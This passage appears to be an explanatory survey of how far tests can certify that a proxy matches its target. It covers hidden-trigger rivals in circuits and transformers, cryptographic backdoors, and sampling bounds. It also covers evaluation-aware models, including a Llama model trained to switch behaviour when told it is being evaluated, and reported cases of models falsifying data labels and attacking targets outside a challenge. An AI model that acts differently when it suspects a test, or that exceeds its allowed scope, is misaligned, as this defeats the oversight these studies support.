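A tester who can design the environments and see the robot's whole policy in each can do much better. Brown and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of others. The tester rescales R so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In both test environments, a robot in any other state can either stay there forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise.

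Suppose the human values a state at 0.6 and the tester will accept an error of 0.05. In the first environment, the gamble from that state has a 55% chance of success, and a robot with the right values should stay. In the second, the chance is 65%, and the robot should take the gamble. If it makes both choices, its rescaled reward for that state must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. By setting the odds separately for each state, the tester can show that the robot's reward is never off by more than 0.05.

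An error of at most δ in the reward for each state changes the return of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). The robot may overrate its own policy by this much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so the gap between their true returns is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 1 on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10. This bound holds for any environment with the same states and the same or a lower discount factor, regardless of which actions are available or where they lead.

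The test uses only two environments, but with 1,000 states the robot has to reveal 1,996 choices. The proof also excludes a robot that is indifferent between all states, because such a robot might make the right choices by luck.

This result does not require the rewards to be weighted sums of known features, but it does require rationality, which lets the tester apply conclusions from the test environments to new ones. A robot that pursues one reward in tests and a different one elsewhere would pass. If such a robot is described as having a single reward that depends on whether it is being tested, then "not being tested" becomes part of the state, and the tester would have to include states with that property in the test.

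The shorter tests with weights and preferences also fail if the tester's list of features is incomplete. Suppose the kitchen robot likes an empty kitchen but avoids one with people in it. A tester who only asks about empty kitchens will certify it. Brown and colleagues regard the shared linear features as their biggest assumption. They point out that a feature can be arbitrarily complex, even the output of a neural network, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a human wants. The assumption is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, but the guarantee still requires a complete list of features, and nobody has one for what might influence a language model.

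### What one extra gate does

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show how much a certificate can grow when the hypothesis class becomes only slightly larger. Their argument starts with a class like the one in the million-answers example, which contains N rivals to the target, no two of them wrong on the same case. An example eliminates a rival only if it lies in that rival's disagreement region. These regions don't overlap, so each example eliminates at most one rival, and every certificate needs at least N examples.

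They apply this to circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate multiplies each of its 0-or-1 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set level. For any target computed by a circuit with at least two layers, and any choice of t input bits, there is a rival for each of the 2ᵗ patterns those bits can form. The rival copies the target unless the chosen bits match its pattern, in which case it gives a fixed verdict that is wrong at least half the time.

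Such a rival needs only one more gate than the target. To detect the pattern 101, for example, the extra gate fires when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 2. Its output goes to the circuit's final gate with a weight large enough to override the other inputs. So if the target needs s gates, a class that allows s + 1 gates contains 2ᵗ rivals that each disagree with the target on a separate set of inputs. Every certificate must include an example from each set, so it has at least 2ᵗ examples. With t = 30 trigger bits, that is 1,073,741,824 examples, which would take 34 years at one per second.

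The same target may have been easy to certify when the class was smaller. One of the paper's examples is a rule that accepts a string of n bits if exactly one bit is 1 or if all of them are. Two gates can compute it. Among circuits with at most two gates, the smallest certificate has n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 examples. For n = 30 this is 497 examples, which are all the strings with 0, 1, 2, 29 or 30 ones. If the proxy might have a third gate, it can use all 30 bits as a trigger pattern and be wrong on only that string. Any string could be the trigger, so the only certificate is the complete list of more than a billion strings.

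Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for simplified transformers, in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring positions. The larger class has one more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in the list that represents each position. Four of these numbers record whether a position matches the trigger pattern, conflicts with it or isn't part of it. The extra head attends to the conflicting positions if there are any. Otherwise, it attends to the matching ones and signals that the whole pattern is present. The last two numbers carry this signal to the output, where it overrides the original result. Certifying any target from the smaller class again takes at least 2ᵗ examples.

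The problem remains even if a few mistakes are allowed. If inputs have 100 bits and 30 of them form the trigger, each rival is wrong on at least one input in 2³¹, or about two billion. Certifying an error rate below that takes more than a billion examples. A fixed tolerance such as 1% requires far fewer, since a number of well-chosen examples proportional to log|H|/ε is enough for an error rate of ε. But 1% of all 100-bit inputs is more than 10²⁸ inputs, and every triggered rival in this example is well within that tolerance.

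### Transformers that check sums

Nothing so far shows that training would produce anything like these constructed rivals. To see what training does produce, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 small transformers at each of three sizes to check binary addition. Each model reads two numbers and a proposed sum, then accepts or rejects the sum. During training, the models also received the correct carries and column totals, which should have pushed them towards the real method.

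A model counted as finished only when it made no errors on two fixed checks, each with up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. Each pair appeared with its correct sum and with every version of that sum with one wrong bit, so each check had 240,000 examples for 10-bit numbers. The researchers then tested the finished models on new pairs.

| Length of the numbers | Test examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in these models |
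|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

The typical faulty 12-bit model was wrong about once in every 3.8 million examples. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models made a mistake on the same example, and the same was true of 40 of the 44 faulty 12-bit models. A tester who knew where the errors were could expose all ten 10-bit models with ten examples, but one drawing examples at random would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 to have a 95% chance of catching them all.

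Testing where errors were likely helped somewhat. Many of the errors had a wrong bit in one of the three highest positions of the sum. A smaller test set with only these wrong sums and the correct ones contained 90.3% of the known error locations for 10-bit numbers and 80.0% for 12-bit numbers, but one faulty 12-bit model made no errors on it.

These models had no planted triggers, and they made errors much less often than the circuits that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis built for the same task. A 10-bit circuit with a trigger is wrong on about one input in a thousand. But as with those circuits, an example that revealed an error in one trained model seldom revealed an error in another, and this is the similarity that matters for certificates.

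### Where the assumption could come from

In each of these results, the tests prove equivalence only because the hypothesis class already excludes any non-equivalent proxy that would pass them. The tester therefore needs a reason to believe that the proxy belongs to the class. More tests of the same kind can only show that it doesn't, as when a third point lies off the line.

The developer of a trained network knows its architecture, and therefore knows its hypothesis class with certainty, but that class is very large. The 10-bit addition checkers had 205,131 adjustable parameters, which at 32 bits each gives about 2 to the power of 6.5 million possible settings. If a slightly smaller network could compute the target, the class may also contain all the rivals with triggers. That condition will often hold, because developers usually give networks more capacity than the task needs.

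A developer might instead argue that training reaches only a small part of this class. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier than their worst-case results suggest. Henry and colleagues study an idealised learner that picks at random among all parameter settings that fit its training data. It favors rules that many settings produce, so it needs fewer examples when the target is simple. They still conclude only that the learned rule is probably right on most inputs. A random sample can give this kind of guarantee, but it is not a certificate. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that good statistical performance does not imply exact learning. It proves lower bounds on the number of examples a statistical learner needs for nontrivial performance at exact learning, and these bounds apply to transformers trained with gradient methods.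 The addition checkers are a small example of the same gap, since they had all passed their checks without an error.

The assumption that a proxy belongs to a particular class is easiest to justify when someone designs the proxy to belong to it, for instance as a weighted sum of ten named features or a controller with a known number of states. However, such a small class may contain no rule that matches the target, in which case a good set of tests will show that the proxy fails. A turnstile controller can be simple enough to certify this way, but a grader of factual accuracy almost certainly can't.

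## What does agreement on a random sample establish?

A tester who can't limit the hypothesis class can still draw test cases at random. If a proxy and its target agree on every case in a random sample, that limits how often they are likely to disagree overall, whatever kind of rule the proxy follows, but it doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

Let p be the disagreement rate, meaning the probability that a case from some source falls in the disagreement region. If the tester draws n cases independently, the chance that proxy and target agree on all of them is

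(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

When p = 3/n, the right-hand side is e⁻³, which is just under 5%. A proxy with a disagreement rate of 3/n or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of agreeing with the target on all n cases. A tester who sees n agreements in n cases can conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

| Cases, all in agreement | Disagreement rate at 95% confidence | Disagreement rate at 99% confidence |
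|---|---|---|
| 100 | Below 3% | Below 4.6% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.154% |
| 300,000 | Below 0.001% | Below 0.00154% |

A single disagreement doesn't make the sample useless. It raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The confidence level describes how often the method produces misleading bounds, so the number of proxies tested matters. A proxy with a disagreement rate of exactly 0.1% passes all 3,000 cases about one time in twenty. If a developer tests 20 such proxies on separate samples, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows no disagreements, and the 3/n bound would be misleading for a proxy selected because it showed none. To cover all 20, the developer can split the 5% error allowance equally among them, which doubles the bound to 6/n.

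A sample with no disagreements needs only 300 cases to put the disagreement rate below 1%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 cases, because results vary much more from sample to sample when agreement and disagreement are equally common. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a tester knows only that each score lies between 0 and 1, the number of cases needed to estimate an average to within ε grows roughly as 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cases, while halving the 3/n bound takes twice as many. The paper's method reduces the number of cases by grouping similar questions and drawing more from the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty. In tests of GPT-4o on three benchmarks, this gave equally accurate estimates with 60% to 80% of the cases.

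### What the sample has to be like

The 3/n bound requires independent cases. If 3,000 test answers respond to only 30 questions, and the proxy tends to judge the answers to a given question either all correctly or all incorrectly, the sample may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases.

The proxy also has to be final before the tester draws the sample. Suppose a developer repairs the proxy after each disagreement and reruns the same 3,000 cases until no disagreements are left. The calculation doesn't apply to that result, because the developer Repaired the proxy until it agreed on those cases. The bound would apply again with a fresh sample drawn after the last repair.

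Measuring agreement also requires knowing the target's value for each case. If a human checker supplies those values, the sample measures the proxy's agreement with the checker. A checker who overrates long answers will agree with a proxy that also overrates them, and adding more cases won't reveal their shared error.

Even when all of this holds, errors can remain. The small transformers that checked binary addition had each passed two tests of 240,000 examples each for 10-bit numbers. If one of those tests had been a random sample, the 3/n bound would have put the error rate below 1 in 80,000. The typical faulty model was wrong about once in 630,000 examples, well below that limit.

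### What a low disagreement rate allows

If a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day, a disagreement rate of just under 0.1% allows nearly 10,000 wrong verdicts daily. These errors may all concern the same subject. If one question in 2,000 is about a drug dose and the proxy is wrong about every one of them, its disagreement rate is 0.05%, and the proxy has a 22% chance of agreeing with the target on all 3,000 cases in a random sample.

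The bound also doesn't measure how harmful each disagreement is. If a tester knows an upper limit on the harm from one wrong verdict, multiplying that limit by 3/n gives an upper bound on the average harm per case. Without such a limit, even a very low disagreement rate is compatible with any amount of harm.

The bound on the disagreement rate can become useless when the cases come from a new source. If every case is at most c times as likely under the new source as under the old one, the disagreement rate can rise by at most a factor of c. For a pharmacy helpline that receives only questions about doses, c is 2,000, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 200%, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100%. The proxy in this example would in fact be wrong about every question. The tester would do better to draw a few hundred cases from the helpline itself.

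### Testing for many environments at once

Drawing a separate sample from each source takes a lot of work if a company serves thousands of hospitals, schools and helplines. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski work out when samples can be shared. They treat evaluation as inference over a family of tasks, each with a source of items and a rule for judging responses. They define a capability as any summary of how a model would respond across the family, such as its average error on each task or its error on the worst one. The evaluator has to estimate this summary from a finite number of judged responses.

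The tasks here are environments, each with its own probability distribution over cases. Wu and colleagues first show that queries can't be shared between environments that have nothing in common. In their construction, each of m environments contains a single question that appears in no other. The model answers each question at random, with an error rate slightly above or below 50%, and these rates are unrelated. Estimating one rate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, and those queries don't help estimate the others, so the total is on the order of m/ε². Estimating only the worst environment's error rate doesn't reduce this total, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which environment is the worst.

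When environments overlap, testing a model for all of them takes fewer cases. Suppose there are 20 medical topics, and each hospital draws its questions equally from 10 of them. There are 184,756 possible hospitals. A tester who samples equally from all 20 topics can evaluate the model for any one of them by ignoring questions on topics that hospital doesn't use. About half the sample is relevant to each hospital, so the tester needs roughly twice as many cases as for one hospital, plus some extra to be confident about all of them at once.

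To measure overlap in general, let q be the distribution that the tester samples from and p the distribution of an environment. The chi-squared divergence χ²(p‖q) is the average, over cases z drawn from q, of

(p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

The chi-squared divergence between an environment's distribution and q is zero if the two are the same, and large if the environment often produces cases that q seldom does. The chi-squared radius V is the lowest divergence that the tester can achieve for the worst-covered environment by choosing q. In the hospital example, each case is either twice as likely at the hospital as under q or never occurs there. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 2 or 0, its squared difference from 1 is always 1, and V is at most 1.

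Wu and colleagues prove that the tester can estimate the model's error in all m environments to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, from a number of cases on the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

The tester draws cases from q and multiplies each case's loss by p(z)/q(z) to estimate the average loss in the environment p. To keep a few heavily weighted cases from dominating the estimate, the tester averages the results in separate blocks and takes the median of those averages. If the environments don't overlap, V is m − 1, and the number of cases needed is again roughly proportional to the number of environments. In the hospital example, the number of cases needed depends on the logarithm of 184,756, about 12.

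The number of cases a tester needs must depend to some extent on the number of environments. Wu and colleagues construct families in which V is at most 1 and any tester still needs on the order of log(m)/ε² cases. They also show that this number must grow in proportion to V, provided that no environment makes any case enormously more likely than the tester's sampling does. It is an open problem whether this holds without that condition. An environment can differ from a given q only on a tiny set of cases, which makes its divergence from that q very large but hardly affects the average error. The method extends to infinite families if every member is close to one of finitely many distributions.

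The tester has to know the environments to calculate the weights, and Wu and colleagues assume the tester knows them completely. A company can estimate how often each topic comes up at a hospital that shares its records, but not among users whose questions it has never seen. If q never produces some of the cases those users ask about, no weighting can correct for the missing cases.

### Being right on every case

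Some targets require exact agreement on every input, which a low average error doesn't guarantee. A calculator that gets one sum in a billion wrong has a very low error rate, but it doesn't compute addition. Wu and colleagues show that testing generally can't establish exact agreement, even if the tester can choose each query based on earlier answers.

Their theorem concerns small Boolean circuits, which read a string of bits and output 0 or 1. Let 1 mean that the circuit has failed on that input. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. Suppose a tester can make 137 million queries and wants to estimate the number of failures to within 1,000. Whatever strategy the tester uses, the estimate will be wrong more than a third of the time for some small circuit.

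The proof uses a coin toss to decide whether the circuit never fails or fails on a block of 2,001 consecutive inputs at a random position. If there is such a block, 137 million queries have at most a 25% chance of hitting it. When no query finds a failure, the tester must still estimate the number of failing inputs. An estimate of 1,000 or less is too low if the block exists, and a higher estimate is too high if it doesn't. The tester is therefore wrong with probability at least ¾ × ½ = ⅜. A circuit needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies inside the block, so only a very strict limit on circuit size would rule out such failures.

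This is consistent with the 3/n bound. A random sample of 137 million cases with no failures would put the failure rate below about 1 in 46 million. The 2,001 failures among 1.1 trillion cases amount to a rate of 1 in 550 million, which is too low for a sample of that size to distinguish from zero.

In some classes of rule, any two different rules disagree on a large share of cases. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether certain positions in a string contain an odd number of 1s. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If a proxy and its target are different parity functions, the proxy has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing with its target on ten random strings.

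The same argument works for any hypothesis class in which every rival to the target disagrees with it on at least a known share of cases. If that share is 1%, then 300 agreeing random cases establish equivalence with 95% confidence. Unlike a certificate, this result can be wrong by bad luck, but the tester doesn't have to work out which cases to use. It is again hard to justify the class, because a large network could be wrong on only a very small share of cases.

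### Behavior that is rare in tests and common in use

A self-driving car tested mostly in a dry climate may encounter snow in one test in 100,000, and then be sold to someone who drives in snow all winter. Srivastava (2026) uses this example in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* to introduce a general model of systems that are safe except when an input has some property, called the trigger. The trigger can be something nobody planted, such as snow, or toxic language that is rare in a test set but common among certain users.

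Let t be the share of test cases that have the trigger and u the share of cases in use. L is how much greater the average loss is on cases with the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava shows that if a tester draws n random test cases and then estimates the average loss in use, the expected error is at least

(uL/4)(1 − t)ⁿ

for either a safe system or one with the trigger, whatever method the tester uses. The second factor is the chance that the sample contains no case with the trigger. When that happens, the two systems produce identical results, and any estimate that is close to the true loss of one will be far from that of the other.

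Suppose that the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test cases and in 20% of cases in use, and that the system may do the maximum harm, a loss of 1, whenever the trigger appears. A sample of 10,000 test cases has about a 90% chance of not including the trigger. The average loss in use could be 0 or 0.2, and no method of estimating it from the sample can guarantee an expected error below about 0.045.

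To meet the trigger at least once with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 300,000 random cases. Srivastava's general formula is ln(1/η)/t, where t is the trigger's rate and η is the permitted chance of missing it. At 95% confidence, this is the 3/n bound solved for the sample size n. Without knowing the rate, the tester can't tell whether the sample was large enough.

A tester who suspects that snow matters can drive the car in snow, and these figures no longer apply. To construct a worst case for testers who choose their cases, Srivastava scatters the trigger over the inputs with a random hash function, so that every new query has the same small chance t of hitting it, whatever the tester chooses. The expected error is then at least (tL/4)(1 − nt). Here t replaces the u in the earlier bound, because a randomly scattered trigger is on average as rare in use as in tests. In the example,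 the lower bound on the error falls from 0.045 to 0.00000225. The result therefore gives a tester who can choose the cases little reason to worry about a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use.

Srivastava recovers that combination by adding cryptography. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor. The system receives pairs of strings and misbehaves only if applying the function to one string gives the other. A random pair almost never passes this check. Someone with the trapdoor can construct pairs that always pass, and so can make the system misbehave on every case in use. A tester without the trapdoor has almost no chance of finding such a pair in feasible time.

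Srivastava has to assume that testers can't compute the function at all. In ordinary public-key cryptography, anyone can compute it in the easy direction, but here that would let a tester pick one string, compute the other and trigger the misbehavior. The construction also assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which is unproven. The result is relevant to deliberate sabotage, in which whoever controls the inputs in use cooperates with whoever built the trigger. It gives no reason to expect an accidental trigger like snow to be equally hard to find, and Srivastava notes that none of these bounds show that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

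Srivastava also considers a tester who can look inside the system with a probe, a detector that reports whether the trigger is active. Let γ be the probe's rate of correct positives plus its rate of correct negatives, minus 1, so that a useless probe scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The paper's bound for estimating the average loss in use to within r, with a chance of failure of at most η, is

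18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

cases from tests and the same number from use. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, then estimating the loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 of each.

This bound looks too optimistic. The proof counts every test case as evidence about the loss when the trigger is active, but with a trigger rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of triggered cases among 62,000 is only 0.6. Cases from use would include many more triggered cases. But if the tester can also observe the losses on cases from use, no probe is necessary, because averaging the losses on 738 of them chosen at random gives the same accuracy and confidence. A probe would be more useful when cases from use are available but judging them takes a lot of work, since it could pick out the cases a person most needs to check.

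### Systems that respond to being tested

For a language model, the trigger could be the absence of any sign of a test. A system is evaluation-aware if it behaves differently depending on signals that it is being tested. Testing such a system on questions drawn at random from real conversations isn't enough, because a case includes everything the system can observe. If the test setup adds an unusual instruction or a simulated tool, the cases may differ from those in use even when the questions match.

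Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, which asks whether unlimited data of a certain kind would single out one hypothesis. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behavior on only a finite set of interaction histories.
2. The possible systems include some whose behavior depends on signals of an evaluation.
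3. Two of the possible systems behave identically on all the tested histories and differently on others.

So no test limited to those histories can distinguish the two systems, because both would produce the same data with the same probabilities.

The third assumption seems to nearly restate the conclusion. The proof also doesn't seem to need the second, since the two systems could differ outside the tests for any reason, as "green" and "grue" do. Santos-Grueiro concedes much of this, calling the theorem illustrative and noting that such pairs of systems exist simply because testing is finite. The theorem doesn't show how likely a real model is to belong to such a pair, which is what a tester needs to know.

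A more informative result in the same paper limits how differently a system can behave in tests and in use. Let R record which of the two settings the system is in, and let Z be everything that the system can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If the setting can affect the system's actions only through Z, then the probability of any kind of action differs between tests and use by at most

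√(2 × I(Z; R)).

This assumes that the two settings are equally likely beforehand and that information is measured in nats. Suppose the settings differ only in a cue that points to the correct setting 60% of the time. The mutual information is about 0.02 nats, so the probability of misbehaving can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. A system reaches that limit if it misbehaves exactly when the cue points to use, which happens in 40% of tests and 60% of cases in use. Testers would quickly notice such a system. A system that misbehaves in under 0.1% of tests would misbehave in under 0.15% of cases in use, because neither value of the cue is more than 1.5 times as likely in use as in tests.

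A cue that sometimes appears in use but never in tests is more dangerous, since a system could misbehave whenever the cue appears and still pass every test. Testers therefore have reason to make tests hard to distinguish from use. These limits describe the worst case, however, because a system that could recognise every test might still behave the same way in use.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half the layouts in use do. One agent always avoids the lava, while a second avoids it when there are many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Across 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second agent 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A tester who removed the guardrails from a few test layouts would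 have noticed the difference almost at once.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to respond with one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. After about 1,500 training examples, the model gave the intended label for every new prompt in both settings. Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence against the view that training's preference for simple rules will prevent such behavior. But the training examples directly rewarded the switch, so the experiment shows that a developer can easily produce an evaluation-aware model on purpose. It does not show how often ordinary training produces one by accident.

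The learned switch also depended heavily on particular phrases in the instructions rather than on a general ability to recognise tests. When Santos-Grueiro rephrased the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave no valid label in two thirds of the cases, and all but one of the 960 valid labels were the one for evaluations.

### How often models recognise tests

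Recent models recognise many tests, though nobody deliberately trained them to. Laboratories mostly measure this by searching a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested. This method measures recognition but not whether recognition changes the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports rates for two very different kinds of test. For one, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had the new model write a replacement, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. This method is meant to forecast behavior before release. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI found that the method makes models less likely to recognize that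 they are being evaluated.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which were real work, not tests. Those conversations came from several models, so Astra's higher rate might reflect flaws in the simulation or a greater tendency to comment on possible tests. To check realism separately, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated by Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%. A different model might find cues that Sol missed.

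Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in six artificial environments that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, used to look for deception and sabotage. It did so in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. In one task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, so by the 3/n bound the rate for such runs is below 0.015%. But Apollo concluded that, because Astra so often showed awareness of being evaluated and there was so little time for testing, its low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

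Counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss cases where it recognises a test without saying so. The news site Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate may be higher than the reported one. Anthropic also measured unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and tried suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated, according to its April 2026 system card. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.

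Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that thinks nothing is real may be less careful. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges. When the instructions didn't say whether Astra could use the internet, it attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When they more clearly ruled out internet use, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't yet say how much this had affected its actions. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly believes they aren't real, these figures overstate the danger. However, the institute says that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

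An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehavior across all the simulated Codex tasks. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model showed signs of being aware of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Astra's remarks about being tested therefore don't explain its better record, though recognizing tests without saying so could still contribute to it.

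The monitor flagged neither model at its highest severity level, which is reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the 54,218 tasks were an independent random sample, the 3/n bound would put the rate of such flags below 0.006%. That bound applies to the monitor's verdicts on simulated versions of OpenAI employees' work. To apply it to the models' misbehavior on customers' tasks, someone would have to show that the monitor detects such plans, that customers' tasks are similar enough to the simulated ones, and that the models act the same way when they don't suspect a test.

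## Why does agreement break down when the proxy is optimised?

The 3/n bound holds for cases drawn at random, but someone who optimises a proxy keeps the cases with the highest scores. A mistake that is rare in a random sample can be common among the cases they keep.

Suppose a language model writes candidate answers to a question, and 0.1% of them are wrong but get a higher score from the proxy than any correct answer does. A developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. That answer will be wrong if the batch contains even one of the overrated answers, which happens with probability

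1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The probability is 1% for a batch of 10 and 95% for a batch of 3,000. To keep it below 5% for a batch of 1,000, no more than about 1 in 19,500 answers can be of this kind. By the 3/n bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 random cases without a disagreement, or 58 per candidate in the batch.

This example assumes the worst about where the mistakes are. If the wrong answers scored no higher than the others, the developer would pick one only 0.1% of the time. If the proxy's only mistake was to underrate some good answers, the developer would miss those but would never pick a bad answer as a result. Optimisation selects the cases that a proxy overrates, so checking the highest-scoring cases predicts the effects of optimisation better than checking more random ones.

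### How far selection moves the distribution

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. It can make any given kind of answer at most n times as likely, because the answer it returns is one of n ordinary draws. So if the proxy disagrees with its target on 0.01% of answers, best-of-10 returns one of those answers at most 0.1% of the time, no matter which ones they are.

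Researchers usually measure the overall change with the KL divergence. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y and q(y) is its probability after selection, the KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI gives the divergence for best-of-n as

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

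Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the proxy prefers the second. Best-of-1,000 almost always returns the second answer, so its probability roughly doubles and the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence can't exceed that, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above one in 10 billion, the formula is off by at most 0.0002 nats for n = 1,000.

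The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per question. Developers who want more optimisation therefore usually turn to reinforcement learning. The divergence measures only how far the answers have moved, and a shift of the same size can raise the target score or severely reduce it.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways this can happen to a proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them further and notes that they often occur together. The table illustrates the four ways with a basketball team that picks players by height.

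| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score | The tallest candidate is usually not the best player |
| Extremal | The relationship seen at ordinary scores doesn't hold at extreme ones | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the target | Thick soles add height but not skill |
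| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the proxy | Players lie about their height |

Garrabrant considers the regressional form the most benign, although it is also the hardest to avoid. The highest score is an overestimate, but picking the option with that score is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate.

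*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal form. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Training against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant points out that the causal form does not occur when people only choose among existing cases. The longest of 20 answers that people wrote without knowing about the proxy may well be the most informative, but asking the same people to write more would not make their answers more informative.

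### Light and heavy tails

Whether heavy selection helps or harms the target depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the target plus an error,

M = G + ξ,

and study the average of G among candidates with the highest M. In most of their results the error is independent of the target, so good and bad candidates are equally likely to get lucky.

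In the mildest case, target and error both follow a normal distribution. If both have mean zero and the same variance, a candidate with a score of 6 has an expected target value of 3, and the other 3 points are expected error. Selecting from more candidates still helps. In standard deviations of the target, the highest scorer's average target value is 1.09 among 10 candidates, 2.29 among 1,000 and 3.44 among a million.

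Very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution, so its tails are called light. They are much more common under a power law, because doubling an error's size makes it rarer only by a fixed factor. The next table shows the effect when the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the other two errors average 0.1, and the power law's density falls as 1/error^3.5. In all three cases, the correlation between proxy and target is about 0.95 over all candidates.

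| Type of error | Average target in the top 7% by score | In the top 1 in 2,600 | In the top 1 in 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Exponential | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power law | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Picking at random would give an average of 0.50. With power-law errors, moderate selection gives excellent results and extreme selection is almost worthless.

A perfect candidate (target 1) needs an error of 1 to reach a score of 2, while a useless one (target 0) needs an error of 2. With exponential errors, the perfect candidate is about 22,000 times as likely to reach that score, and the ratio is the same for every higher score. With normal errors, the ratio grows as the score rises. With power-law errors, the ratio is only 5.7 for a score of 2 and falls to 1.03 for a score of 101. An error of 101 is hardly rarer than an error of 100, so almost everyone who reaches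 a score that high does so by luck.

For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb: never select a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. For the power law in the table this gives 31%, which seems too cautious, since the average target value keeps rising until selection narrows to about the top 7%. They also show that a heavy-tailed error does no harm in the long run if the target's tail is heavier, because the highest proxy scores then mostly belong to candidates with very high target values.

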